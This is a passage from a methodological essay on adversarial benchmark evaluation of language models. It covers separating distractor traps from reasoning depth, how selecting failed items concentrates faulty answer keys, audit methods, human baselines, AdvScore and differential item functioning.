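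Anyone who claims that traps hurt more on long problems should therefore specify the scale. The claim also requires a lot of data. With 200 unrelated items in each cell, the 7-point figure has a standard error of 5.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. About 500 items per cell would reduce the margin of a 95% interval to 7 points. The separate effects of the trap and the depth are easier to establish because they are larger and each involves only two cells.

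### More hard items or different items

Few existing benchmarks contain all four kinds of item. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, offer a method that works with less. They start by writing a model's accuracy as a weighted sum:

accuracy = sum over all difficulty levels *h* of (share of items at level *h*) × (accuracy at level *h*)

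An adversarial set can contain a larger share of hard items than a standard set, or different items at the same level of difficulty. If only the shares differ, the model's accuracy at each level stays the same, so reweighting the levels recovers its accuracy on the standard set. Reweighting cannot do this if the items at a given level are different.

The invented table can serve as an example, with difficulty measured by the number of steps. Suppose 80% of the standard items are short, so the model scores 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 80 = 94.4%. On a second set of plain items, only 20% of them short, it scores 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 80 = 83.6%, and reweighting the short items to 80% restores the 94.4%. On a set of trap items, also 20% short, it scores 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50%, a drop of 44.4 points from the standard set. The same reweighting raises this only to 65%. The larger share of long items therefore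 accounts for 15 points of the drop, and the other 29.4 points remain after adjusting for length.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the recovery on three image collections. In one test, half of the adversarial set was an ordinary sample of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and the other half contained the hardest of the remaining pictures. A neural network scored 69.1% on this set. Reweighting gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original distribution, against a measured 76.7%. In another test, they selected equal numbers of hard items from each class of clothing, which changed the mix of items at a given difficulty. For one network, the estimate was then 78.8%, against a measured 75.0%. The method works well when its assumption holds, but these experiments involved small image classifiers and no items with deliberate traps.

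Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by the average error of many earlier systems. If a trap causes errors in all of those systems, reweighting by this measure will treat the trap's effect as ordinary difficulty. Counting the steps in the correct solution avoids this problem because the count does not depend on any model's errors, but it leaves out everything else that makes an item hard.

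### Traps in simple problems

The clearest examples of items that target a failure mode without requiring many reasoning steps are problems that people can answer almost immediately. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi et al., 2026), whose name stands for "Don't Reason", contains 150 prompts meant to trigger needless reasoning. One prompt describes a recipe that uses 60% of 200 mL of milk in the batter and splits the rest equally between frosting and glaze, but also says that the frosting uses 70 mL. The correct response points out the contradiction, because an equal split would give the frosting 40 mL. A version of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction early, then produced more than 29,000 tokens trying to make the numbers work. Another prompt asks for the color of some stage curtains amid arithmetic about street blocks and music tempo, but never mentions the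 color.

The researchers gave 25 of the prompts to colleagues, who averaged 82% and usually needed fewer than 20 words. On the full set of 150 prompts, GPT-4o got 59% right, while o3-mini got 2 prompts right and DeepSeek-R1 got 1. These scores cover only the first 1,000 tokens of each response, so a low score can reflect slow answers as well as wrong ones. Averaged over the models, responses in some categories were up to 70 times as long as GPT-4o's. With instructions to refuse unanswerable questions and no length limit, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both did better than GPT-4o.

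Bamgbose and colleagues conclude that too much reasoning hurts accuracy, but some of their results don't support this. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, got 39% right at low effort and 41% at high effort, so more reasoning did not make it noticeably worse. On the mathematical prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64% against GPT-4o's 16%, despite much longer responses. The choice of prompts also favors GPT-4o, because the researchers looked for ones on which reasoning models wrote much more than a non-reasoning baseline. DNR Bench is good evidence that capable models can fail problems that don't require many steps, but weaker evidence that the extra reasoning causes the failures. It also has no standard items from which to calculate an accuracy drop.

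### Distractors with a fixed number of steps

Stronger evidence comes from tests that add misleading text without changing the required reasoning steps. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used questions that require two steps, or hops, each drawing a fact from a separate paragraph. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs hockey team played its home games. The model must find the arena's name in one paragraph and its capacity in another. GPT-4 wrote two false paragraphs, one placing the team's *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena and another giving that arena 4,500 seats. Together they form a complete chain to a wrong answer, but a careful reader can reject it because the question asks about home games.

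The false paragraphs replaced irrelevant ones, so every question still came with ten paragraphs, and they were slightly shorter on average than the originals (81 words against 96). The correct solution still needed two hops. Even so, F1, which gives partial credit, fell from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5 and from 67.7 to 53.2 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 lost 14 points in the hardest setting, which had four false paragraphs. For three of the four weaker language models, false paragraphs lowered scores more when they formed a complete false chain than when they did not connect, which fits the intended failure mode of following a plausible chain without checking every detail. GPT-3.5 showed a slight difference in the other direction.

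An older test of two-hop questions looks similar but changes how many reasoning steps a model needs. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) found that 26 of the 50 questions they checked had a one-hop shortcut. One question was what an organization of football statisticians voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The intended solution is to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find his award. But only one paragraph mentioned a vote by that organization in 1992, so a model could skip the first hop. After Jiang and Bansal added paragraphs about other people with similar awards, one system's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%.

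The added paragraphs are misleading, but they also force a model to take a step it could previously skip. The drop therefore combines the effects of misleading text and an extra reasoning step, even though both versions of the question are designed to have two hops. Test makers who count steps should count those in the shortest route to the answer, which may be fewer than they intended. Current models may no longer need this shortcut. Bhuiya and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three newer language models, and none did worse with the added paragraphs.

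Some benchmarks vary both the traps and the number of reasoning steps. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems about the number of shops in different places. They controlled the number of steps (2 to 5) and the number of irrelevant quantities (1 to 15), and tested six models on 100 problems per condition. At five steps, adding irrelevant quantities lowered Grok-3-Beta's accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. In these figures, a solution counts as correct only if every equation in it is correct. Final-answer accuracy also fell, but by less.

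Yang and colleagues report that distractors do more harm on deeper problems. Their curves show this for accuracy measured in percentage points, but the formula they fit to the results is doubtful. According to the formula, Grok-3-Beta's errors on five-step problems grow in proportion to the number of distractors raised to the power 0.49. Going from 1 distractor to 15 would then multiply the errors by 3.8, which is impossible because the model already gets 57% wrong.

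*PetriBench* (2026) does the same with more recent models. Its questions are about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reacted very differently to the same changes. On questions about deadlock, distractors hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash far more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions about the smallest number of moves, distractors had little effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its accuracy fell as the depth increased. Each cell has only 50 questions, so small differences are uncertain, but these were large. This suggests that distractors do more than add steps, since otherwise the two models should respond to both changes in roughly the same proportion.

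*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) also varies depth and distractors separately, using artificial logic chains and 16 open-weight models. However, it tests more than one distractor on only two of the models in one part of the study, and it warns against assuming that models fail at the same depths on problems in ordinary language.

### LogiHard, a disputed case

Sometimes a single change to a test item could count as either targeting a failure mode or demanding more reasoning steps. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng et al., 2026) presents LogiHard, a method that makes multiple-choice logic questions harder. The four original options become statements I to IV, only one of which is true. The new options are claims about those statements, such as "only I is true", "I or III is true" and "II is not true", and the model must select every correct claim. If statement I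 is the true one, all three of these claims are correct.

Twelve leading models did much worse on the transformed questions than on the ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 57.5% to 31.7%, and Qwen3.6-plus fell from 51.7% to 5.0%. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 84% on the ordinary questions and 79.5% on the transformed ones.

Liu and colleagues say the transformation adds reasoning steps, and they estimate about 16 logical operations for a typical question. But they attribute the drop to a specific failure, in which models stop after finding one or two correct claims. In 58.3% of responses to the transformed questions, the model stopped early although it had recognized other correct claims in its reasoning. Of the 408 failures they examined, 21% involved misunderstanding the logic, while 90% involved failing to turn correct judgments into a complete set of choices. This mistake is specific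 and repeatable, and the volunteers seldom made it.

Early stopping cannot explain the whole drop. The models correctly answered only 31.2% of the questions with one correct claim, where there were no further correct claims to miss, and 12.4% of those with two or more. Ordinary errors compounding across claims could also produce scores this low. A model that judged each of six claims correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole question right 26% of the time, and the twelve models averaged 25%.

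The number of operations does not predict the results well either. Checking "only I is true" requires knowing about all four statements, while checking "II is not true" requires knowing about just one. Yet accuracy was 52.1% on claims of the first type and 41.7% on simple negations. Negation, or how closely a claim resembles the original answer, seems to matter more than the number of operations.

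The test design makes it hard to separate the effect of stopping early from the effect of added logic. The ordinary and transformed sets contain different original questions, and the program picked each model's questions based on that model's earlier answers. The volunteers, by contrast, saw the same 30 questions in both forms. A better test would add two conditions. One would ask models to select all the true statements from a simple list with several correct entries, which tests early stopping with little added logic. The other would use the compound claims but tell the models that exactly one is correct. LogiHard is good evidence that many models stop too early, but without those conditions, its overall drop does not measure the size of that weakness.

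### Long chains as a failure mode

A critic could reject the whole distinction by arguing that failure on long chains is describable and repeatable, and is therefore a failure mode too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. They tested four small open models on seven kinds of tasks that can be made longer without requiring a new skill. In one, the model had to track a state through up to 50 actions by named people. Accuracy fell as the tasks grew longer, but some kinds of error were much more common than others. At 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. This kind of error became much more common as the chains got longer, while other errors changed little.

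The causes were also fairly specific. Li and colleagues found that certain attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text, pushed the models toward the wrong answer. Switching off a single head often restored the right answer. A method that chose which heads to switch off during a response raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 6.8 points. These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that a long chain merely gives a model more chances for random slips.

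The critic could add that traps often work by creating extra reasoning steps. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models wrote longer responses when the prompt contained misleading material. When five responses to each question were sorted by length, the longer ones were less accurate on all four benchmarks if the prompt contained distractors. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on two of the benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) similarly describes tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy, although the same models stay accurate on standard arithmetic. However, extra reasoning can also help models handle distractors. In *DAGGER* (2026), models trained to reason at length coped better with distractors in mathematics problems, but they used many more tokens.

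These findings rule out a simple division between weaknesses related to traps and those related to length. A long item can be adversarial if its maker predicts a particular error, such as recalling the wrong name, and compares the item with an equally long one that gives no opportunity for that error. But the steps an item requires are different from the steps a model takes. The pencil problem still needs one multiplication, however long a model spends thinking about the short pencils. If the trap leads to a longer response, that is part of how the trap works, so a comparison between items that require the same number of steps correctly counts it as an effect of the trap.

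The two kinds of difficulty also call for different fixes. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two frontier models became unreliable on deep problems, and that letting them write and run code prevented much of the loss. Code would not help a model that wrongly subtracts the short pencils, because the program would carry out the same mistaken subtraction.

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, though only for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They trained one copy on problems without distractors and another on problems with many distractors, all with at most 15 steps. They then tested both copies on problems of up to 15 steps and on problems of 16 to 22 steps.

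| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, no distractors | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| With many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

On the shorter problems, training with distractors reduced the drop they caused from 46 points to 4. It barely helped with depth. Accuracy on the longer problems stayed below 20% even without distractors, too low to show much about the distractors' effect. The longer problems also exceeded the length of anything in the training data, so unfamiliar length may be part of the difficulty. Still, such uneven improvement would be unlikely if the distractors had hurt the model only by making the problems longer.

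## Faulty items and the comparison with human test-takers

A model can solve an item that contains a trap or requires many steps, but if the answer key is wrong, a correct response earns no point. If a question has two defensible answers, the score depends on which one the key lists. These faults lower accuracy without revealing any weakness in the model. A few of them barely affect the score on a large standard set, but selecting items that a model failed concentrates them in the adversarial subset.

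### How selection concentrates faults

Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a model misses 5% of the other 980. It fails 49 sound items and, if it answers the 20 miskeyed ones correctly, appears to fail those too. Of the 69 apparent failures, 20 are key errors. That is 29%, although only 2% of the original items had a wrong key. In general,

faulty share of failures = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *e*)

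where *f* is the share of items with wrong keys and *e* is the model's error rate on sound items. The problem gets worse as models improve. A model that misses only 1% of the sound items fails about 10 of them, and key errors then make up 67% of its apparent failures.

Fresh attempts correct for bad luck but not for wrong answer keys, because a model that knows the right answer will fail a miskeyed item every time. Other models will fail it too, so selecting only items that several models fail increases the share with wrong keys. If three models each miss 5% of the 980 sound items independently, all three will miss an average of only about 0.1 items, so nearly every item selected will have a wrong key. Real models share many errors, so the effect is less extreme in practice.

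These faults can greatly inflate an accuracy drop. If another model solves 80% of the 49 sound items but is marked wrong on all 20 miskeyed ones, it scores 57% on the 69 items, and 23 points of its accuracy drop come from the wrong keys.

### What audits have found

Items that are hard for models are often ones that people disagree about. MNLI and SNLI include five annotators' labels for each item. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, annotators agreed less on the items left after AFLite filtering, and agreement fell further as the adversary model got stronger. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model was the adversary. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models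 on how well they predict the spread of human answers, since a single majority label hides the disagreement.

For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 older benchmarks, gave each question to several leading models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks. The table gives some of their results, with errors averaged over the models they tested.

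| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Faulty questions found | Average errors before cleaning | Average errors after cleaning | Share of errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 72 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
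| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On GSM8K, the 27 faulty questions made up 9% of the total and caused about half of the errors, a weaker concentration than in the invented example. Cleaning removed only about 5 errors per model, so a typical model had given the key's answer to most of the faulty questions. Many ambiguous questions evidently have a usual reading that both the key and the models' answers reflect. The share of errors due to faults varies too much between benchmarks for anyone to assume a standard correction.

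Cleaning up the bad questions made some genuine failures easier to see. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

The procedure misses any faulty item on which all the models agree with the key, so the counts are minimums. It also removes faulty items that lower models' scores but leaves those that raise them. To check an accuracy drop fairly, reviewers should inspect random samples of both the standard and adversarial items, by the same rules and without seeing how the models answered. If the items are in matched pairs, they should remove both items when either is faulty.

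### Finding faults from response patterns

Checking thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers first look for suspicious patterns in the models' results. On a sound item, stronger models should usually do better than weaker ones. If the strongest models fail an item that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly success on each item correlates with success on the others in nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On GSM8K, the method also helped find 16 bad questions that the platinum review had missed.

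Many of the faults were in the grading. One question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had faults, and about 28 of those were grading problems of this kind. To find such a fault, someone has to read the responses as well as the question and its key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analyzed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, long used for school exams, is a family of statistical models that jointly estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's properties. For every item, Land and Bikel fitted two curves for the chance of matching the answer key, one approaching 100% as ability rises and the other falling to zero. They flagged the 874 items that the falling curve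 fitted better. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabeled.

They trace many of the errors to how the benchmarks were built. Some answer keys mark a response as better because it meets a formal rule, such as being concise, even though the other response is better. Others contain mistakes copied from an older benchmark. One reward model (a model trained to grade responses) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because its training data included the benchmark's answers. Wrong keys can therefore raise the score of a model trained on leaked answers while lowering the score of one that solves the questions.

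These audits have a serious limitation for adversarial items, because stronger models can fall for a trap more often than weaker ones. On the DNR Bench prompts, GPT-4o did much better than newer reasoning models within the length limit. A response-pattern audit would flag such items even if their keys were right. Land and Bikel also used GPT-5.4 to combine several strong models' judgments of each key, so if strong models shared a mistake, the flag and its confirmation could both be wrong. Truong and colleagues warn that even sound items can correlate negatively when a benchmark measures more than one skill. It is therefore better to have a person check flagged items than to delete them automatically.

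### Badly written questions

An item can be confusing even if its answer key is correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for exam questions. Among other things, the rules require clear language, plausible wrong options and exactly one right answer. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest.

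This 8-point difference is about as large as some published accuracy drops, but the writing may not have caused the errors, because badly written items may also cover harder material. Even the best automated judge agreed imperfectly with human reviewers on writing flaws, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, removing the flawed items moved some models up or down the ranking by two places, more than removing the same number of items at random did.

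Attempts to make a benchmark harder can add faults. MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the share of items flagged for having more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but the model added "does not change" as a wrong option, which means the same thing. In HellaSwag, whose makers used models to write wrong options and filter out easy items, every sampled item broke at least two rules.

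Asking models to repair faulty questions only partly solves the problem. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite TruthfulQA questions and gave them a list of the flaws, about two thirds of the rewritten questions still broke at least two rules, and more than half had a new flaw.

### Subtracting the human drop

People can provide a check that doesn't depend on other models. A *human baseline* is the accuracy of people on the same items under stated conditions. If wrong keys or confusing wording make the adversarial items harder for everyone, people's accuracy should drop as well. Subtracting their drop leaves the part that is specific to the model:

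excess drop = (model's standard accuracy − model's adversarial accuracy) − (people's standard accuracy − people's adversarial accuracy)

Suppose a model gets 95% of the standard items and 80% of the sound adversarial items right, while people get 92% and 90%. The model's accuracy drops by 15 points and people's by 2, a difference of 13 points. Now suppose 10% of the adversarial items have wrong answer keys, and neither the model nor people give the keyed answers. Measured accuracy on the adversarial items becomes 72% for the model and 81% for people, so the drops grow to 23 and 11 points. The model's drop is now 8 points too large, but the difference between the two drops is 12 points, close to the true value of 13.

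The correction can be large. After AFLite filtering of SNLI, human accuracy fell by about 10 points and that of a retrained RoBERTa fell by 30, so the human drop was about a third of the model's.

However, a well-made adversarial item can mislead people too, so subtracting the human drop may remove part of a real weakness in the model. A user who gets a false answer is no better off if many people would have made the same mistake. A report should therefore give both the model's full drop and its excess over the human drop, along with the accuracy of the model and of people on each set of items.

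### Who the people should be

The right human comparison group depends on the claim being tested. For general abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They should receive the same instructions, answer format and tools as the models. For specialist questions, the test needs people with the relevant training, because a general sample would fail many standard items and its accuracy could not drop much further. The same people should attempt both standard and adversarial items, or people should be randomly assigned to one kind. Otherwise, a difference between the groups can look like a drop in accuracy.

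Published human baselines often have methodological shortcomings. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), a workshop paper by Wei, Paskov and colleagues, reviewed 113 baselines and identified such shortcomings. A later version, *Position* (2025), calls for more rigor and transparency. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires evaluators to state how many people took part and their qualifications. It also recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance.

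A sample may be large enough to estimate average accuracy fairly well but too small to estimate the drop precisely. When accuracy is near 90%, estimating the human drop to within 5 points takes about 300 independent answers to each kind of item. Synthetic Web found a 5-point human drop from 50 questions, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. This result is compatible with no human drop, but not with one near GPT-5's 46.9 points.

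Judging individual items takes even more data. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), 300 medical students gave six answers to each of 1,737 questions. The total of more than 10,000 answers is enough for a good overall average. But if three of six students get a question right, the 95% interval for the true share of students who would do so runs from 19% to 81%. If all six get it right, the interval still extends down to 61%. Six answers per question are therefore too few to show that people reliably answer one question correctly and are split on another.

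### AdvScore

AdvScore is a more elaborate way to use human answers. Sung and colleagues designed it to measure how adversarial a data set is, with a reward for questions that separate skilled from unskilled test-takers and a penalty for ambiguous ones. It starts from the two-parameter model of item response theory, which puts people and AI models on one scale of skill:

P(correct) = σ(γ × (β − θ))

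Here β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the item's difficulty, and γ is its *discrimination*, meaning how sharply success depends on skill. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If their skill is 1 higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73% when γ is 1 and 88% when γ is 2.

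After fitting this model to all the responses, the calculation has four steps:

1. *Human–model margin.* Take the people with above-average skill among people, and the models with above-average skill among models. Find the average skill of each group, β_H and β_M. The margin μ is the predicted chance that a person of skill β_H answers the item correctly, minus the same chance for a model of skill β_M.
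2. *Discount for disagreement.* Take the expert people, whose skill is more than one standard deviation above the human average. Calculate each one's predicted chance of success. The average deviation of these chances from their mean is δ, and the margin is divided by 1 + δ.
3. *Bonus for discrimination.* Calculate how much statistical information the item gives about skill, added up over the whole scale. For this model the total equals γ. The bonus is κ = 1 − e^(−γ), which is near 0 for an item that barely depends on skill and near 1 for one that depends on it sharply.
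4. *Combine.* The item's AdvScore is μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ), and a data set's AdvScore is the average over its items.

Sung and colleagues applied this to four data sets, including one they made themselves, AdvQA. Expert trivia writers drafted 399 questions for it using an interface that showed several models' answers, and 182 remained after editing and complaints from players. One question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter in "BRICS". A person answered "Putin", but GPT-4 gave only the country, "Russia". Of the other three data sets, TrickMe also contains trivia questions written to fool models, FM2 contains claims to check against evidence, and Bamboogle contains questions that combine two facts.

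| Data set | Margin μ | Bonus κ | Disagreement δ | Published AdvScore | Recomputed from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

For AdvQA, 0.17 ÷ 1.08 × 1.93 = 0.30. Small differences from the published scores are expected because the inputs are rounded and the published score averages the items' scores instead of combining the averages. The negative scores mean that skilled models were expected to do better than skilled people on FM2 and Bamboogle.

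Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding newer models as they appeared. TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 but then fell sharply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. AdvQA's score fell least and was the highest in 2024. Only one model is from 2020 and one from 2021, so the early scores are based on very little data. The newest models are from 2024, so none of the scores describes today's models.

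The discount doesn't penalize ambiguity as intended, because δ measures how much the experts' *predicted* chances differ, not whether their actual answers differ. According to Sung and colleagues, an ambiguous question has a discrimination near zero. Every expert then has a predicted chance of about 50%, so δ is about zero and there is no discount. A clear question that sharply separates good experts from excellent ones gets a larger discount. In the table, δ is highest in the two data sets with the highest discrimination, which fits this pattern. Ambiguous questions still score low, because a discrimination near zero also makes the margin small.

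### Why every item gets the same sign

A more basic problem affects the margin. Suppose skilled people have an average skill of 1 and skilled models 0.5. The margins for three invented items are:

| Item | Difficulty θ | Discrimination γ | Skilled people | Skilled models | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 88% | 82% | +0.06 |
| Medium, sharply discriminating | 0.75 | 3 | 68% | 32% | +0.36 |
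| Very hard | 3 | 1 | 12% | 8% | +0.04 |

The three margins vary a lot in size, but all are positive. When discrimination is positive, a higher skill always means a higher chance of success, so the margin has the same sign as β_H − β_M, which doesn't depend on the item. The discount and the bonus can't change the sign, since both multiply the margin by a positive number.

Sung and colleagues restrict discrimination to positive values, so this applies to AdvScore. They report that every AdvQA question had a positive score. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People got it right 45% of the time and models 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. The formula implies a margin of −0.21, although the raw gap was 0.28 in people's favor. Sung and colleagues present such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. A simpler explanation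 is that models did better on Bamboogle as a whole, which forces every item's margin below zero. However, Sung and colleagues also list an FM2 claim with a slightly positive margin, 0.02, in a data set whose average is negative. That can't happen within a single fit, and the BRICS question's margin also differs between tables, so the examples may come from more than one fit.

AdvScore is thus a reasonable summary of whether skilled people beat skilled models on a whole data set, but it can't identify which items are adversarial. In a set with one excellent adversarial item and 181 ordinary trivia questions, all 182 could have positive scores if the people were good at trivia.

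The result also depends heavily on who the human test-takers were. AdvQA's human answers came partly from teams of three or four trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from online workers, one of whom answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Some of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 may therefore come from who was recruited rather than from the questions.

The assumption of a single skill scale is doubtful in any case. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) tested language models on China's university entrance exam and found that a curve based on how difficult the questions are for people fitted the models' results poorly. If questions that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa, each item needs a separate difficulty for each group.

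### Comparing people and models of equal skill

*Differential item functioning* (DIF) allows for this. An item shows DIF if test-takers from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite equal overall skill. Exam designers use the method to find questions that are unfair to some students, such as a mathematics problem whose wording is hard for non-native speakers.

Suppose people average 12 out of 20 on the other items in a test and models average 17. If 60% of each group gets one item right, the item looks equally hard for both. But if 90% of people who score 17 on the other items get it right, it is much harder for models than for people of the same skill. AdvScore would give this item a negative score, like every other item in the test, because the models are more skilled overall.

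A common way to test for DIF is logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × R + *b*₂ × G + *b*₃ × R × G

R is the test-taker's score on the other items, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. If *b*₃ is zero, *b*₂ is the models' advantage at equal skill, which is negative when the item is harder for them. If *b*₃ is not zero, the difference changes with skill. Since *b*₂ can be positive for one item and negative for another, the method can single out individual items.

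In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare students with six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbots took a 22-question chemistry test, which 931 students had also taken, and a university entrance exam. On a chemistry question that required reading a diagram of particles in a solution, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot attempts were correct, and the regression confirmed that chatbots did worse on it than equally skilled students. Other questions that were harder for chatbots depended on subtle wording or long calculations. The chatbots did better than equally skilled students on several questions built around common student misconceptions. On one of these, about conservation of mass, 98% of chatbot attempts and 48% of students were correct.

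To look for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam and only a few unstable questions on the chemistry test, mostly ones that were poorly related to the rest of the test. This check is useful, but it could not reveal false alarms caused by repeated attempts, because the random groups contained different students. The chatbot data consist of 20 attempts by each of six chatbots, which provide much less evidence than 120 independent test-takers.

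For an adversarial benchmark, R should be the score on the standard items. If R includes other adversarial items, their traps will make the models' overall skill look lower, and the comparison will hide part of the effect. If every item contained an equally effective trap, none would stand out. The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* describes a related remedy that repeatedly removes suspicious items from the matching score.

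The tutorial also stresses that DIF is necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. DIF can have many causes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated benchmark items with their English versions and found significant DIF in 48.3% of items in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, and 31.8% in MMLU, although nobody had built traps into these items. A DIF flag therefore shows that an item is unusually hard for one group, but not which feature makes it hard.

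DIF can help separate some faulty items from traps. If the key is wrong and people and models both give the right answer, both will score badly and the difference at equal skill will be small. But some keys contain a popular misconception. People who share it will be marked right, while models that answer correctly will be marked wrong. Such an item shows strong DIF against models and looks like a good trap, so the key still needs to be checked even when models are compared with people.

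## Testing whether the intended failure mode caused the drop

Sound answer keys and a comparison with people can show that an adversarial subset is unusually hard for a model, but not why. It is circular to call the items well targeted because strong models fail them, and then call the models weak because they fail well-targeted items.

Suppose a test maker writes 200 items to catch models that accept false premises, and a model's accuracy is 25 points lower on them than on the standard items. Accepting the false premises could cause a drop of that size, but so could struggling with longer wording, avoiding an answer option that the standard items lack, or having memorized the standard items during training.

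To break the circle, a tester needs a result that is likely if the intended failure mode caused the drop and unlikely otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, measures how much such a result helps:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the failure mode was the cause ÷ probability of the result if something else was)

Suppose that in the pencil problem, 80% of the errors caused by the clause about short pencils are answers of 6, compared with 10% of other errors. When a model wrongly answers 6, the odds that the clause misled it rise eightfold. The size of the drop barely changes those odds, because many causes can produce a 25-point drop.

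Six checks can give more useful results. They all depend on the answer keys being right and the compared items needing the same number of steps.

### A harmless change of the same size

Any change to an item can lower accuracy, because the new text may be longer, less familiar or awkwardly worded. A tester can measure this with a third version of the item, which changes as much text as the trap does but gives the model no particular reason to go wrong. The drop then splits into two parts:

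accuracy drop = (standard − harmless version) + (harmless version − trap version)

If a model gets 95% of the standard items right, 91% of the harmless versions and 70% of the trap versions, altering the items accounts for 4 points of the drop and the trap for 21.

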